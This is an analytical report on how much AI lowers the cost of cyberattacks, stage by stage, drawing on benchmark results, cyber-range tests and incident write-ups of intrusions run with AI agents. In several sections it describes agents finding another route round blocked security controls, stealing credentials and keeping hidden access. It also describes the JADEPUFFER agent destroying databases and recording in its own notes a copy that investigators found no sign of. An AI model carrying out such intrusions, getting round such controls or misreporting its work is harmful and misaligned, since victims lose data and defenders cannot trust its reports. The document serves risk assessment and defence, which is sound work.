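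An AI model can save attackers a lot of money even if it rarely succeeds. Rubrik (2026), a data security company, describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 solved a software analysis challenge in about ten minutes for $1.73. A human expert had needed 12 hours, which would cost nearly $3,000 at the salary used in the expert survey. Even if the model had succeeded only once in 50 attempts, each success would have cost about $87, plus the time needed to tell which attempt had worked. This is only one challenge, but a model would have to be very unreliable before the human became cheaper.

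Conversely, a model might solve every challenge at some stage and save the attacker almost nothing, because the attacker already has a free tool for the job. Measuring time and money directly, as the framework originally proposed, would avoid this problem. A practitioner quoted in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, whose company sells AI-based security testing, called the public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by late 2025 and said new ones should measure the effort or cost of longer attacks.

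### How far to trust the cost ranking

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of attackers' costs are subjective and depend on context. They asked the experts for ranges and confidence ratings, had them all imagine the same attacker, and had a second expert comment on or revise every case. This second review should catch careless mistakes, but all ten experts worked for the same company and may overlook the same things.

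The experts also had detailed descriptions of what the attackers did at each stage. Repeating a known attack costs less than inventing one, because the original attackers also spent resources on every approach that failed. The figures therefore probably understate the cost of stages that involve a lot of searching, such as reconnaissance and finding new flaws, and AI may help a good deal with those stages.

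A single case can also change the ranking. By average cost, actions on objectives is the most expensive stage at $525,000. Most of that comes from SolarWinds, a 2020 spying campaign that reached its victims through a software company's updates. Without it, the average falls to $16,500, and the stage drops to fifth if the other averages stay the same. By share of cost, the stage ranks third with or without SolarWinds, so that ranking is steadier and better to use.

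None of the 13 cases looks much like an attack on a 300-person manufacturer. An analyst assessing the pump firm should borrow the method and make new estimates, and should ask in particular whether the attacker pays for a stage once or for every target. In this invented example, a criminal spends 80 hours preparing tools and can then use them against as many firms as he likes:

| Work | Hours | Share if he attacks one firm | Share per firm if he attacks forty |
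|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing tools, once | 80 | 66% | 5% |
| Researching the firm | 4 | 3% | 9% |
| Contacting the clerk | 2 | 2% | 5% |
| Working inside the network | 30 | 25% | 68% |
| Stealing and encrypting data | 6 | 5% | 14% |

An AI model that halves the time needed to prepare the tools saves this criminal a third of his work if he attacks one firm, but only about 2% if he attacks forty. The same saving could matter a great deal to someone who has never attacked anyone because he couldn't spare the first 80 hours. Estimates of how many new attackers AI will bring in should therefore be based mainly on the one-off work, and estimates of how many more firms existing attackers will target should be based mainly on the work they repeat for each attack.

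## Estimating AI's effect before and at entry

The evidence on AI's effect on attacks up to initial access is uneven. There are almost no measurements for reconnaissance and fairly good ones for writing attack code.

### Reconnaissance

Without AI, reconnaissance can take anywhere from minutes to months. A criminal who scans the internet for one vulnerable product needs to know almost nothing about the firms that run it. In Google's expert survey, reconnaissance made up 19% of an attack's cost on average. AI can plausibly do much of this work, which is mostly reading and summarising. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the US telecoms company Verizon, lists choosing targets among the tasks for which attackers now use AI.

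No public measurements from 2025 or 2026 seem to compare the time or cost of reconnaissance with and without AI. The closest is Google's 2025 test of reconnaissance skills, which measured only solve rates. An analyst will therefore have to guess, and should use a wide range. An inexpensive study that timed a few people researching the same firms with and without an AI model would give a better estimate.

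For ordinary crime the answer may not matter much, because targets are already plentiful. CISA catalogues flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In one of Verizon's datasets for 2025, 35% of the catalogued flaws that scanners detected, or 184 million cases, were still open four weeks later. Many of these may be on machines that outsiders can't reach, but the rest are still far more than criminals have time to use.

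The criminal in the earlier example spent 42 hours on each of forty firms, including four hours on research. If AI did all the research for him, he could work through 44 firms in the same total time, or 10% more. A longer list of possible victims wouldn't help him, because he can't get through the list he has.

There are two exceptions. An attacker who wants one particular organisation can't switch to an easier one, so research on that organisation may decide whether the attack is possible. Research also matters more if AI speeds up everything else. If the criminal's 30 hours inside each network fell to three, his four hours of research would rise from 10% of the work to 27%.

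### Preparing malware

Many intruders already have malware or can get it from someone else, so AI's effect depends on what it adds to the existing supply. Verizon studied this with Anthropic by looking at 793 users whom Anthropic had acted against for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. For each technique these users sought help with, Verizon counted the malicious programs and hacking tools in ATT&CK that already performed it. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known program or tool.

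So AI was mostly reproducing things that existing tools could do. This probably saves a competent criminal some programming time and helps a beginner more, but Verizon did not measure the time saved. The count also doesn't show whether newly written malware gets past antivirus software more often than a well-known program would, which could be the main benefit. Verizon acknowledges that this method could not have detected a completely new technique, because ATT&CK lists only known behaviour.

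### Finding flaws and writing exploits

An exploit uses a software flaw to make a system do something it shouldn't, such as run the attacker's code. Finding the flaw and writing the exploit are separate tasks, and AI's recent progress looks quite different on each.

The best evidence comes from *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), in which the AI research group Epoch AI reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave this model to selected organisations in April 2026 to help them secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead.

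This is good evidence of a real jump in skill but weaker evidence about break-ins, partly because several of the benchmarks make the task easier than a real attack. ExploitGym, for example, has 898 real flaws, but it describes each flaw to the model and switches off the standard security protections. ExploitBench leaves the protections on but covers only 41 flaws, all in one browser component. A seven-month lead also means that models would have reached the same level around November 2026 anyway if the earlier trend had continued.

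Epoch AI had no flaw-finding benchmark with room left for improvement, so it looked at how many flaws companies were reporting. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But people were also searching much harder, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws, so if searching had tripled, the same amount of searching would have found only about 20% more flaws than before.

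Other evidence suggests that the gain from Mythos Preview itself was modest. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding it from scratch. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, which supports a large effect from AI in general but not from Mythos Preview in particular.

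Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. This seems right, so the uplift in finding flaws could be very large against a baseline without AI but small against one that includes the models of early 2026.

### From a new flaw to a break-in

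Microsoft's latest *Digital Defense Report* (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026. *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026) reports that Microsoft puts the median time from discovering a flaw to weaponising it at under 24 hours, and that some exploits now take only a single prompt. A downward trend in this time is plausible, since Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025) had already described the time available for patching as shrinking from weeks to days or even hours.

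This median time from discovery to weaponisation depends on how both terms are defined. "Discovery" could mean the day a researcher first noticed the flaw or the day the public learned of it, and these may be months apart. "Weaponisation" presumably means having a working exploit, not using it in an attack. The median may also exclude flaws that were never weaponised, in which case AI could double the number of weaponised flaws without changing the median. A short time now is evidence of AI's effect only if we know how long similar flaws took to weaponise before.

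How much an exploit's speed matters depends on how fast defenders patch. Verizon found that 60–70% of catalogued flaws were still open a week after detection, whatever the year, and 35% were open after four weeks in 2025. Nearly twice as many systems are therefore open to an exploit that arrives after one week instead of four. Cutting the time from a week to a day can increase the number of open systems by at most about two-thirds, because at least 60% are still open after a week. Getting from four weeks to one may therefore have helped attackers more than getting from a week to a day. This is only a rough guide, since Verizon counts from when a firm's scanner detects the flaw, which may be well after the flaw was discovered.

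Much exploitation doesn't depend on speed. Verizon examined 991 catalogued flaws that attackers had recently exploited. Nearly half were under almost constant attack, and about 80% of those dated from before 2024. These figures count flaws rather than victims, and one new flaw in a popular product can produce thousands of victims. Verizon also found that attackers tend to drop flaws. The chance that they return to one falls by roughly half after 30 days without exploitation and halves again by 90 days. Verizon attributes this to a limit on how many exploits and scans attackers can keep going at once, and notes that AI could remove this limit. If so, attackers should start returning to old flaws more often, which would be worth tracking.

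### How intruders get in

Verizon's figures for how breaches begin are the natural starting point for weighting the routes. The table also includes the figures for manufacturers from Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), because they fit the pump firm more closely.

| First step of the breach | All sectors, 2025 edition | All sectors, 2026 edition | Manufacturers, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
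| Exploited flaw | 20% | 31% | 38% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% | 13% |
| Stolen credentials | 22% | 13% | 11% |
| Pretexting | Not listed | 6% | Not listed |

Pretexting means deceiving somebody in a live exchange, such as a phone call to the help desk. If pretexting had not been added to the list, the share for stolen credentials would have fallen only to 16%. The table also understates the role of credentials because it covers only the first known step, while intruders abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches.

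Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws more to slow patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Their data support this. The typical organisation had 16 catalogued flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of such flaws, down from 38%. The breaches in the data date from November 2024 to October 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, so they can't show the effect of the jump that Epoch AI found.

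Microsoft's data run to June 2026 and show a similar rise. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reports that exploited public-facing applications rose from 15% to 24% of incidents, and considers AI a likely cause. AI may be a cause, but the share grew by a factor of about 1.6 in both companies' data, and Verizon's data come from an earlier period. That is some reason to doubt that the newest models were responsible.

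Phishing is the route where AI's measured effect on a single step seems largest and its effect on breaches is least clear. Virtualization Review reports a click rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails against 12% for standard ones, but adds that email filters are equally likely to block both. Click rates also vary widely between tests, and the median in the simulated email campaigns that Verizon collected was 1.4%. Phishing accounted for 44% of the entry techniques for which people misusing Anthropic's AI sought help, yet its share of breaches in Verizon's data stayed at 16%. Verizon suggests that AI may not be raising the success rate against organisations, but a flat share is weak evidence because the number of phishing breaches could have grown as fast as the total. In Microsoft's data, by contrast, phishing rose from 7% of incidents to 23%, according to Coker. Some of this rise may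 be relabelling, since a separate category for other social engineering fell from 15% to 7%. The two categories together rose much less, from 22% to 30%.

### Why the route's share matters

If attackers keep using each route as often as before, a higher success rate on one route raises total breaches only in proportion to that route's share of breaches. Using Verizon's figures for all sectors, if AI doubled the success rate of attacks on software flaws, total breaches would rise by 31%. Doubling the success rate of attacks with stolen credentials would raise the total by 13%. For manufacturers, the increases would be 38% and 11%.

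However, attackers will switch routes if one becomes much better than the others. In this invented example, an intruder can try to enter the pump firm with a stolen password, which works 20% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 10% of the time without AI.

| Success through a software flaw | Intruder picks the better route | Intruder tries both routes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (without AI) | 20% | 28% |
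| 18% (modest help from AI) | 20% | 34% |
| 30% (strong help from AI) | 30% | 44% |

Modest help from AI nearly doubles the success rate of the software route, but it doesn't help an intruder who tries only the better route, because the password route is still more likely to succeed. Strong help triples the success rate of the software route but raises the chance of getting in by only about half. The last column assumes that the two routes fail independently. A firm that neglects its patches may well neglect its passwords too, so trying both routes probably adds less than the column shows.

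The same reasoning applies to defences. If the firm closed the software route completely, an intruder with strong AI help who had been trying both routes would still get in 20% of the time.

Switching looks fairly easy for criminals. In *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy*, Palmer (2026) describes how they can phish for credentials, buy them from other criminals or guess weak passwords. An executive at the security company CrowdStrike told Palmer that intruders had lately been "logging in rather than hacking in".

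Some criminals buy access that somebody else has already gained. In the offers that Verizon analysed, access through an ordinary account typically cost about $700, and through an administrator's account about $1,300. At the salary used in Google's expert survey, $700 pays for less than three hours of work. These prices put a rough limit on what AI can save a criminal at entry. If he doesn't mind which firm he attacks and can buy access to one for $700, an AI model that gets him in for nothing saves him $700. The limit doesn't hold for a spy who needs one particular network, since access to it may not be for sale. Sellers can use AI too, so a sustained fall in these prices would be a sign that AI was making entry cheaper, although a fall in demand would also lower them.

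### Evidence by stage

The last column shows how confident an analyst can be about AI's effect on real intrusions. This confidence is often lower than confidence in the measurement itself.

| Stage | Measure | Size of effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Time or cost per target | No direct measurement; at most 10% more targets in the example above | Low |
| Preparation: malware | Known programs that already do what AI helped with | Median of 55; fewer than 2.5% of cases involved rare techniques | Medium that AI mostly repeats known techniques; low on time saved |
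| Preparation: finding flaws | Serious flaws reported by 21 organisations | 142% and 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending also rose | Low for the gain from Mythos Preview |
| Preparation: writing exploits | Epoch AI's benchmark index | Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend | High for the jump in skill; low for extra break-ins |
| Preparation: speed | Median time from discovery to weaponisation | Under 24 hours | Low to medium, because the start, end and baseline are unclear |
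| Initial access: exploited flaws | Share of breaches in Verizon's data | Up from 20% to 31% | Low that AI was the main cause |
| Initial access: phishing | Click rate and share of breaches | 54% against 12% for clicks; share flat at 16% | Low |
| Initial access: stolen credentials | Share of breaches in Verizon's data | Down from 22% to 13%, partly through a change in the list | Very low; nothing here isolates AI's effect |

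## Estimating AI's effect after entry

The criminal in the earlier example spent 42 hours on each firm, 30 of them working inside its network. AI could therefore save him far more time after entry than before it, if it can do the work. Tests on simulated networks and intrusions in which attackers used AI agents provide evidence that it can. An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it issue commands, read the results and choose what to do next.

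### Why the work inside a network needed people

An intruder can write a deceptive email or a piece of malware in advance, but can't prepare much for a network that no outsider has seen. At the pump firm, the intruder logs in as the clerk and finds a few shared folders. The intruder then has to find out which other machines matter, whose password would open them and which servers are badly configured, and each answer changes the next step. Security specialists call this hands-on-keyboard work. Some malware, such as NotPetya, spreads without it, but its developers have to choose the method beforehand. That may be enough to damage many machines, but it doesn't work well for finding a specific one, such as the machine that holds the backups.

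After entry, an intruder needs skill mostly to make decisions. In lateral movement, according to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, an intruder has to work out which credentials open which machines, when to move on or dig deeper, and how to avoid alerting anyone. (Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, supplied the challenges for Google's 2025 test.) Persistence takes less judgement but needs upkeep. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* describes intruders as traditionally relying on one or two backdoors and losing access once defenders removed them.

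*To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire*, from the security vendor CrowdStrike, argues that this dependence on people limited the speed and scale of attacks. An agent that could do the work would loosen that limit, because a criminal can run as many copies as he can pay for. Failed attempts would also take less of his time, although more attempts would leave more traces for defenders to find. As late as March 2026, Microsoft had not seen attackers use agents on a large scale, partly because of doubts about reliability, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage*.

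### The AI Security Institute's two ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well agents do this work on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for trying out attacks safely. "The Last Ones" is a corporate network with a 32-step attack that ends in the theft of data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and describes the skills the agent has to combine: reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft, lateral movement and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a factory or power station. In both, the attacker starts with access to the network.

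Folkerts and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. They limited how many tokens, or short pieces of text, each model could read and write in one attempt. With a limit of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and the best run reached three.

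Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, meaning a later saved version of the same model, and gave the results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Average steps on The Last Ones (of 32) | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
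|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 with 10 million tokens | Never | Never |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 with 10 million tokens, 16 with 100 million | Never | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 22 with 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | About 22 with 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | — | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

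The average for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI first reported that the model completed two attempts in ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and later reported three.

Ten attempts are too few to reliably detect small differences between models. Two equally good models would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The later checkpoint also finished a range that the earlier one could not, which makes a real improvement more likely. The rise from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview is far too large to be luck.

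AISI has given two estimates of how long a human expert would need to complete The Last Ones, 14 hours in Folkerts et al. and 20 hours in the Mythos Preview evaluation. At the salary used in Google's expert survey, that labour would cost about $3,400 or $4,800. An analyst should carry both figures through the calculation.

AISI's public range results seem to stop with these models of spring 2026. Developers have released newer models since, so the scores are probably a minimum for what AI can now do on such networks. Attackers may also care about open-weight models, which they can download and run without a provider watching. In 2025 these trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests. AISI later measured smaller gaps, but cautioned that the gaps don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

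### Where the models stalled

The steps on AISI's ranges follow a set order, so the number completed shows roughly how far a model got, but it overstates how much of the work the model did. The best run in the study by Folkerts and colleagues completed 22 of 32 steps (69%), but an expert would need only about six of the full 14 hours (43%) for those steps. The last ten steps would take an expert longer, at about 48 minutes each compared with about 16 for the first 22.

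Every generation of models did better with more tokens, and Folkerts and colleagues found no point at which the gains stopped. They also note that using more tokens takes no particular skill. But ten times as many tokens took Opus 4.6 only from 9.8 steps to about 16. If every further tenfold increase added another six steps, the model would need roughly 400 times its largest token budget to finish, and probably more because the last steps are longer. Mythos Preview finished within the existing budget. For an attacker stuck halfway, waiting for a better model may therefore work better than buying more tokens.

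The averages also indicate how far Mythos Preview got when it failed. The earlier checkpoint completed about 220 steps in its ten attempts, and its three complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven runs must have averaged about 18 steps each, so a typical failure came a little past halfway. On Cooling Tower, this checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure there is little evidence of whether it could attack the industrial equipment.

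Lack of technical skill doesn't seem to be the main reason for these failures. Mythos Preview solved AISI's longest separate tasks, which would take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar gap between separate skills and whole attacks. According to Irregular, a model that has to join tasks together can lose track of earlier findings, follow a dead end, fail to fix its own mistakes or act on outdated information about the network. AISI's step counts can't show which of these problems stopped Mythos Preview, but all of them are more likely in a long attack than in a short test.

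### What a range without defenders cannot show

AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once it had access.

Even weak defences could make a large difference over 32 steps. Suppose defenders have a 3% chance at each step of noticing the intruder and ending the attack. The intruder would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only 38% of the time, so a model that completes 60% of its attempts on the undefended range would complete about 23%. The real figure could be lower, since a single step may take many commands, any of which could raise an alarm. It could be higher, because the tests gave the models no reason to avoid detection, and they might act more carefully if an attacker told them to.

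A range's designers also make sure that it has a complete attack route, whereas a real firm may have fixed the one flaw an intruder needs. But a firm with hundreds of machines may have side routes that a range with a fixed order of steps lacks.

CyScenarioBench partly fills these gaps. Irregular studies real incidents, turns the attackers' choices into attack trees and builds new networks around them, with monitoring software that reacts to the intruder and simulated employees who may fall for a trick. The benchmark tests models on single tasks, on one branch of a tree and on whole campaigns with several possible routes. A model that passes the single tasks but fails the branch has trouble combining skills, which is more useful to know than a total score. Irregular acknowledges that simulated defenders can't fully match real ones, that its measure of how errors build up is coarse, and that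 the tests don't yet properly cover teams of agents.

AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but there seem to be no public results from one yet. Until there are, most evidence about defended networks has to come from real intrusions.

### Three intrusions with AI agents

The clearest record of agents at work comes from Argentina. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes a CrowdStrike report of 21 October 2026 on four attackers who all used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One attacker compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations and took credentials and medical records from at least one of them. This attacker ran two agents, a "Supervisor" that picked the next task and an "Executor" that carried it out. In one network, security controls blocked the agents' first attempt, and 29 seconds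 later the agents tried another route to the server that manages the organisation's accounts. Seventeen minutes after that, they had taken five scrambled passwords from the server.

The agents therefore handled at least part of the lateral movement and credential theft, including deciding what to try next. The human set up the agents and presumably chose the targets. CrowdStrike could see this division of work because the attacker had left the agents' software in a folder that anyone on the internet could open.

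Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack that Palo Alto Networks' incident-response team investigated. The attacker got in through an exposed interface. AI agents then mapped the network, searched the company's code for passwords and other secrets, and used them to reach the system that stored the administrators' credentials. The agents also stole keys to the company's cloud services and ran the company's own AI systems for the attacker. The attack took less than ten hours. The human attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions.

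Unit 42 found parallel calls to several AI models, structured notes that agents had passed to each other, and scripts that an AI model had almost certainly written. During the ransom negotiations, the attacker also admitted using agents. That admission is weaker evidence, because an extortionist has good reason to sound formidable, but the files support it.

Unit 42 estimates that human operators would normally have needed about two weeks to carry out the attack. The attack was at least 34 times faster if that means 14 calendar days, or at least eight times faster if it means 80 working hours per person. The total labour saved could be greater still, because Unit 42 compares the attack to the work of several teams.

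Microsoft's case involves an internet service provider, and the AI's part in it is much less certain. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) gives Microsoft's account, which The Hacker News summarises in *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). The intruder was reading subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, and had planted hidden access on three neighbouring servers within 13 minutes. When connections to the outside failed, the intruder built a relay through another machine.

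Microsoft linked the attack to AI because the compromised machines were communicating with a server that hosted the control page for CyberStrikeAI, an AI tool made for authorised security testing. Microsoft adds that this connection doesn't show how the operator and the AI divided the work. An agent could have run every stage after entry or only a few. The attack's speed is weak evidence of an agent, because a prepared script can be just as fast. The repeated changes of account, tool and route after each failure are better evidence, although a skilled person could have made some of them. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw similar behaviour in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a national rail operator and two universities.

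### Are ordinary intrusions now a commodity?

CrowdStrike concludes that its four cases "likely demonstrate that agentic AI commoditizes baseline offensive cyber operations". A commodity is cheap, widely available and much the same from any supplier. If routine intrusions have become one, the supply of skilled intruders no longer limits how many firms criminals can attack.

*Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that two of the four attackers used quite simple software to run their agents and still got into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike infers from this that the main barrier to scaling up is the token budget, not difficult engineering. Even the budget may not be a firm limit, since the attacker in Unit 42's case used the victim's AI accounts and left the victim to pay. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Columbus that the agents used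 no new exploits.

Attackers don't have to build the software either. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes attackers adopting ready-made tools such as CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX. The intruder in the Microsoft case recently replaced one with a modified copy of the other on the same server, as if the two were interchangeable.

However, CrowdStrike saw the agents in its four cases only because the attackers had made the basic mistake of leaving their tools in folders open to the internet. In one way this strengthens CrowdStrike's argument, because it suggests that someone careless, and perhaps not very skilled, can still break into 15 organisations with agents. But we can't tell from these cases how often such people succeed. CrowdStrike could have published the same four profiles whether five careless attackers had tried or 500. Agents would be remarkably effective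 in the first case, but would have helped most of the attackers very little in the second.

The exposed tools also can't show what careful attackers do. Such attackers may get much more out of agents, or they may avoid them because agents are too easy to detect.

Other cases show that attackers who leave their tools exposed aren't the only ones using agents. Unit 42 learned of its case from a victim. In September 2026, attackers broke into a Dutch non-profit that handles reports of software flaws, and the organisation said that AI agents had run everything after entry. In July, an Amazon decoy server recorded an agent completing an attack without a single syntax error, a clear improvement on the model in Google's 2025 test, which often got commands slightly wrong. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, by Unit 42's Dekel and Fakterman (2026), also describes several campaigns in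 which agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces.

Detecting an intrusion is easier than learning what AI did in it. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that targeted more than 200 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's threat hunters saw the attacks, but that the AI agents' transcripts came from a control server the group had intermittently left exposed. Without that exposure, CrowdStrike would still have known about the intrusions, but it would have known much less about who or what was making the decisions.

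Counts of such intrusions are rising fast. In September, CrowdStrike said it had tracked 26 cases in 30 days (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). Columbus reports that by 21 October, the company's count for the second half of 2026 was triple its total for the first half. The second half was then less than four months old, so the monthly rate had risen about fivefold. Some of this increase probably came from investigators learning to recognise agents, and CrowdStrike sells protection against them, but some of it is likely real.

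The commodity claim is probably right about access to the tools and about poorly defended targets, but it is unproven for success rates. Logs of every target a group of attackers tried, including the failures, would be the best test. Prices for stolen access would also help. In Verizon's data, access through an administrator's account typically sold for about $600 more than access through an ordinary one. If agents have made privilege escalation easy, that gap should shrink.

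### Estimates for the three stages

The range results allow a rough estimate of the labour saved. Suppose an agent finishes 30% of networks by itself, matching the success rate of the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and does half the work on the rest before the criminal takes over. His 30 hours inside each network fall to an average of 10.5. If the agent finishes 60%, they fall to six. In the time he used to spend on 40 firms, he could attack 75 in the first case and 93 in the second, compared with 44 if AI did only his reconnaissance, but all of it. The estimate ignores the time he spends supervising the agent and working out what it did before it got stuck. It also assumes that he can finish the job himself, which a beginner can't.

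AI's effect on the chance of success depends more on the stage and the target.

AI's effect on **privilege escalation** depends on how the intruder gets the extra rights. In all three incidents, the intruders made progress by finding credentials on machines they had already reached. In the two incidents where details of the method are available, they searched through code or application files. Language models are very good at reading large amounts of text quickly, so an analyst should expect a large effect at a firm that leaves passwords in shared folders and old scripts, and a smaller one at a firm that doesn't. A survey of the firm's files would improve this estimate more than another AI benchmark.

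For **persistence**, agents make it easy to keep many ways back in. In Unit 42's case, they set up overlapping access in five kinds of place, from cloud accounts to the system that builds the company's software. If a clean-up has an 80% chance of finding each hidden way in, an intruder with one keeps access 20% of the time, and an intruder with five keeps at least one 67% of the time. But if each also has a 10% chance of raising an alarm beforehand, having five raises the chance of an alarm from 10% to 41%. Both calculations assume that the five are independent, but a defender who finds one will usually look for more. Firm rules can still stop an agent. In the same case, controls on changes to the files that configure the company's cloud systems prevented the attacker from planting backdoors in them.

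Speed may matter more than the number of footholds. The original intruder at the pump firm needed access for two weeks, long enough for a password change to end the attack. An intruder who finishes in ten hours is much less likely to lose access that way. The analyst may therefore be able to drop persistence from the required stages of a quick ransom attack, though a spy who wants to stay for a year still needs it.

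For **lateral movement**, the completion rates of 30–60% are a reasonable starting point only where nobody is monitoring the network. They cover the whole attack after entry, so multiplying them by separate figures for the other two stages would count those stages twice. The estimate for a firm with good round-the-clock monitoring should be much wider and start well below 30%. The pump firm has no night-time monitoring, so an agent that starts on a Friday evening would face conditions fairly close to those on AISI's range.

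## Estimating AI's effect on theft, disruption and payment

To make money, an intruder who controls the pump firm's file server and backups still has to find something the firm would pay to protect, then steal or encrypt it, persuade the firm to pay, and turn the payment into money he can spend. AI can do much of the technical work, but whether he makes money depends on other people's decisions, such as whether the firm agrees to pay.

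| Step | Work AI can do | What other people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Find what is valuable | Read and sort files | What data the firm keeps, and where |
| Steal or encrypt it | Run the copying or encryption and fix errors | Whether staff cut the connection in time |
| Defeat the backups | Find and delete the copies within reach | Whether the firm keeps copies that nobody can alter |
| Negotiate | Draft messages and research the firm's finances | Whether the firm and its insurer will negotiate |
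| Get paid | Very little | Whether the firm pays, and whether a bank stops the money |
| Launder the money | Plan and automate transfers | What launderers charge, and what police seize |
| Use stolen intelligence | Translate, search and summarise | Whether the spy's employer acts on it |

AI can probably influence a victim's decision to pay most by helping attackers destroy backups. In a hypothetical example, 15% of firms pay if their backups survive and 45% pay if they don't. If AI raises the share of attacks that destroy backups from 40% to 80%, the share of firms that pay rises from 27% to 39%. More persuasive ransom messages would probably matter less. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* from Resilience, a US cyber insurer, describes an attacker who lowered the demand to a design firm from $2 million to $800,000, but the firm restored its encrypted data and paid nothing.

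Some gangs now skip encryption and only threaten to publish stolen data, which backups can't prevent. But victims have good reasons not to pay. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, says in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that victims can't verify that the thieves have deleted the data, and that paying rarely removes the duty to notify regulators. One gang's leaked chat logs identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret.

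The need to launder ransoms is unlikely to limit ransomware gangs. The *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, describes specialised networks that sell laundering as a service. Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). The ransoms Chainalysis traced that year came to only about 1% of that amount.

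### What the AI did in the JADEPUFFER attack

Resilience says a ransomware operation called JADEPUFFER ran from reconnaissance to destroying data with no human operator. The first investigator's report, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), from the security company Sysdig, supports much of this description. An AI agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on a company's server, deleted the originals and wrote a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases, choosing them partly by how valuable it judged them to be. When one deletion failed, the agent worked out why and corrected its next attempt.

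The extortion was badly done. The agent displayed the encryption key once but never saved or sent it, so Clark concluded that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The agent wrote in its code notes that it had first copied the databases to another server, but Clark found no evidence of this. The payment address in the ransom note is a well-known example from Bitcoin's documentation, which the model may have reproduced from its training data. The address also belongs to a working wallet, and Clark could not tell whether the attacker controlled it.

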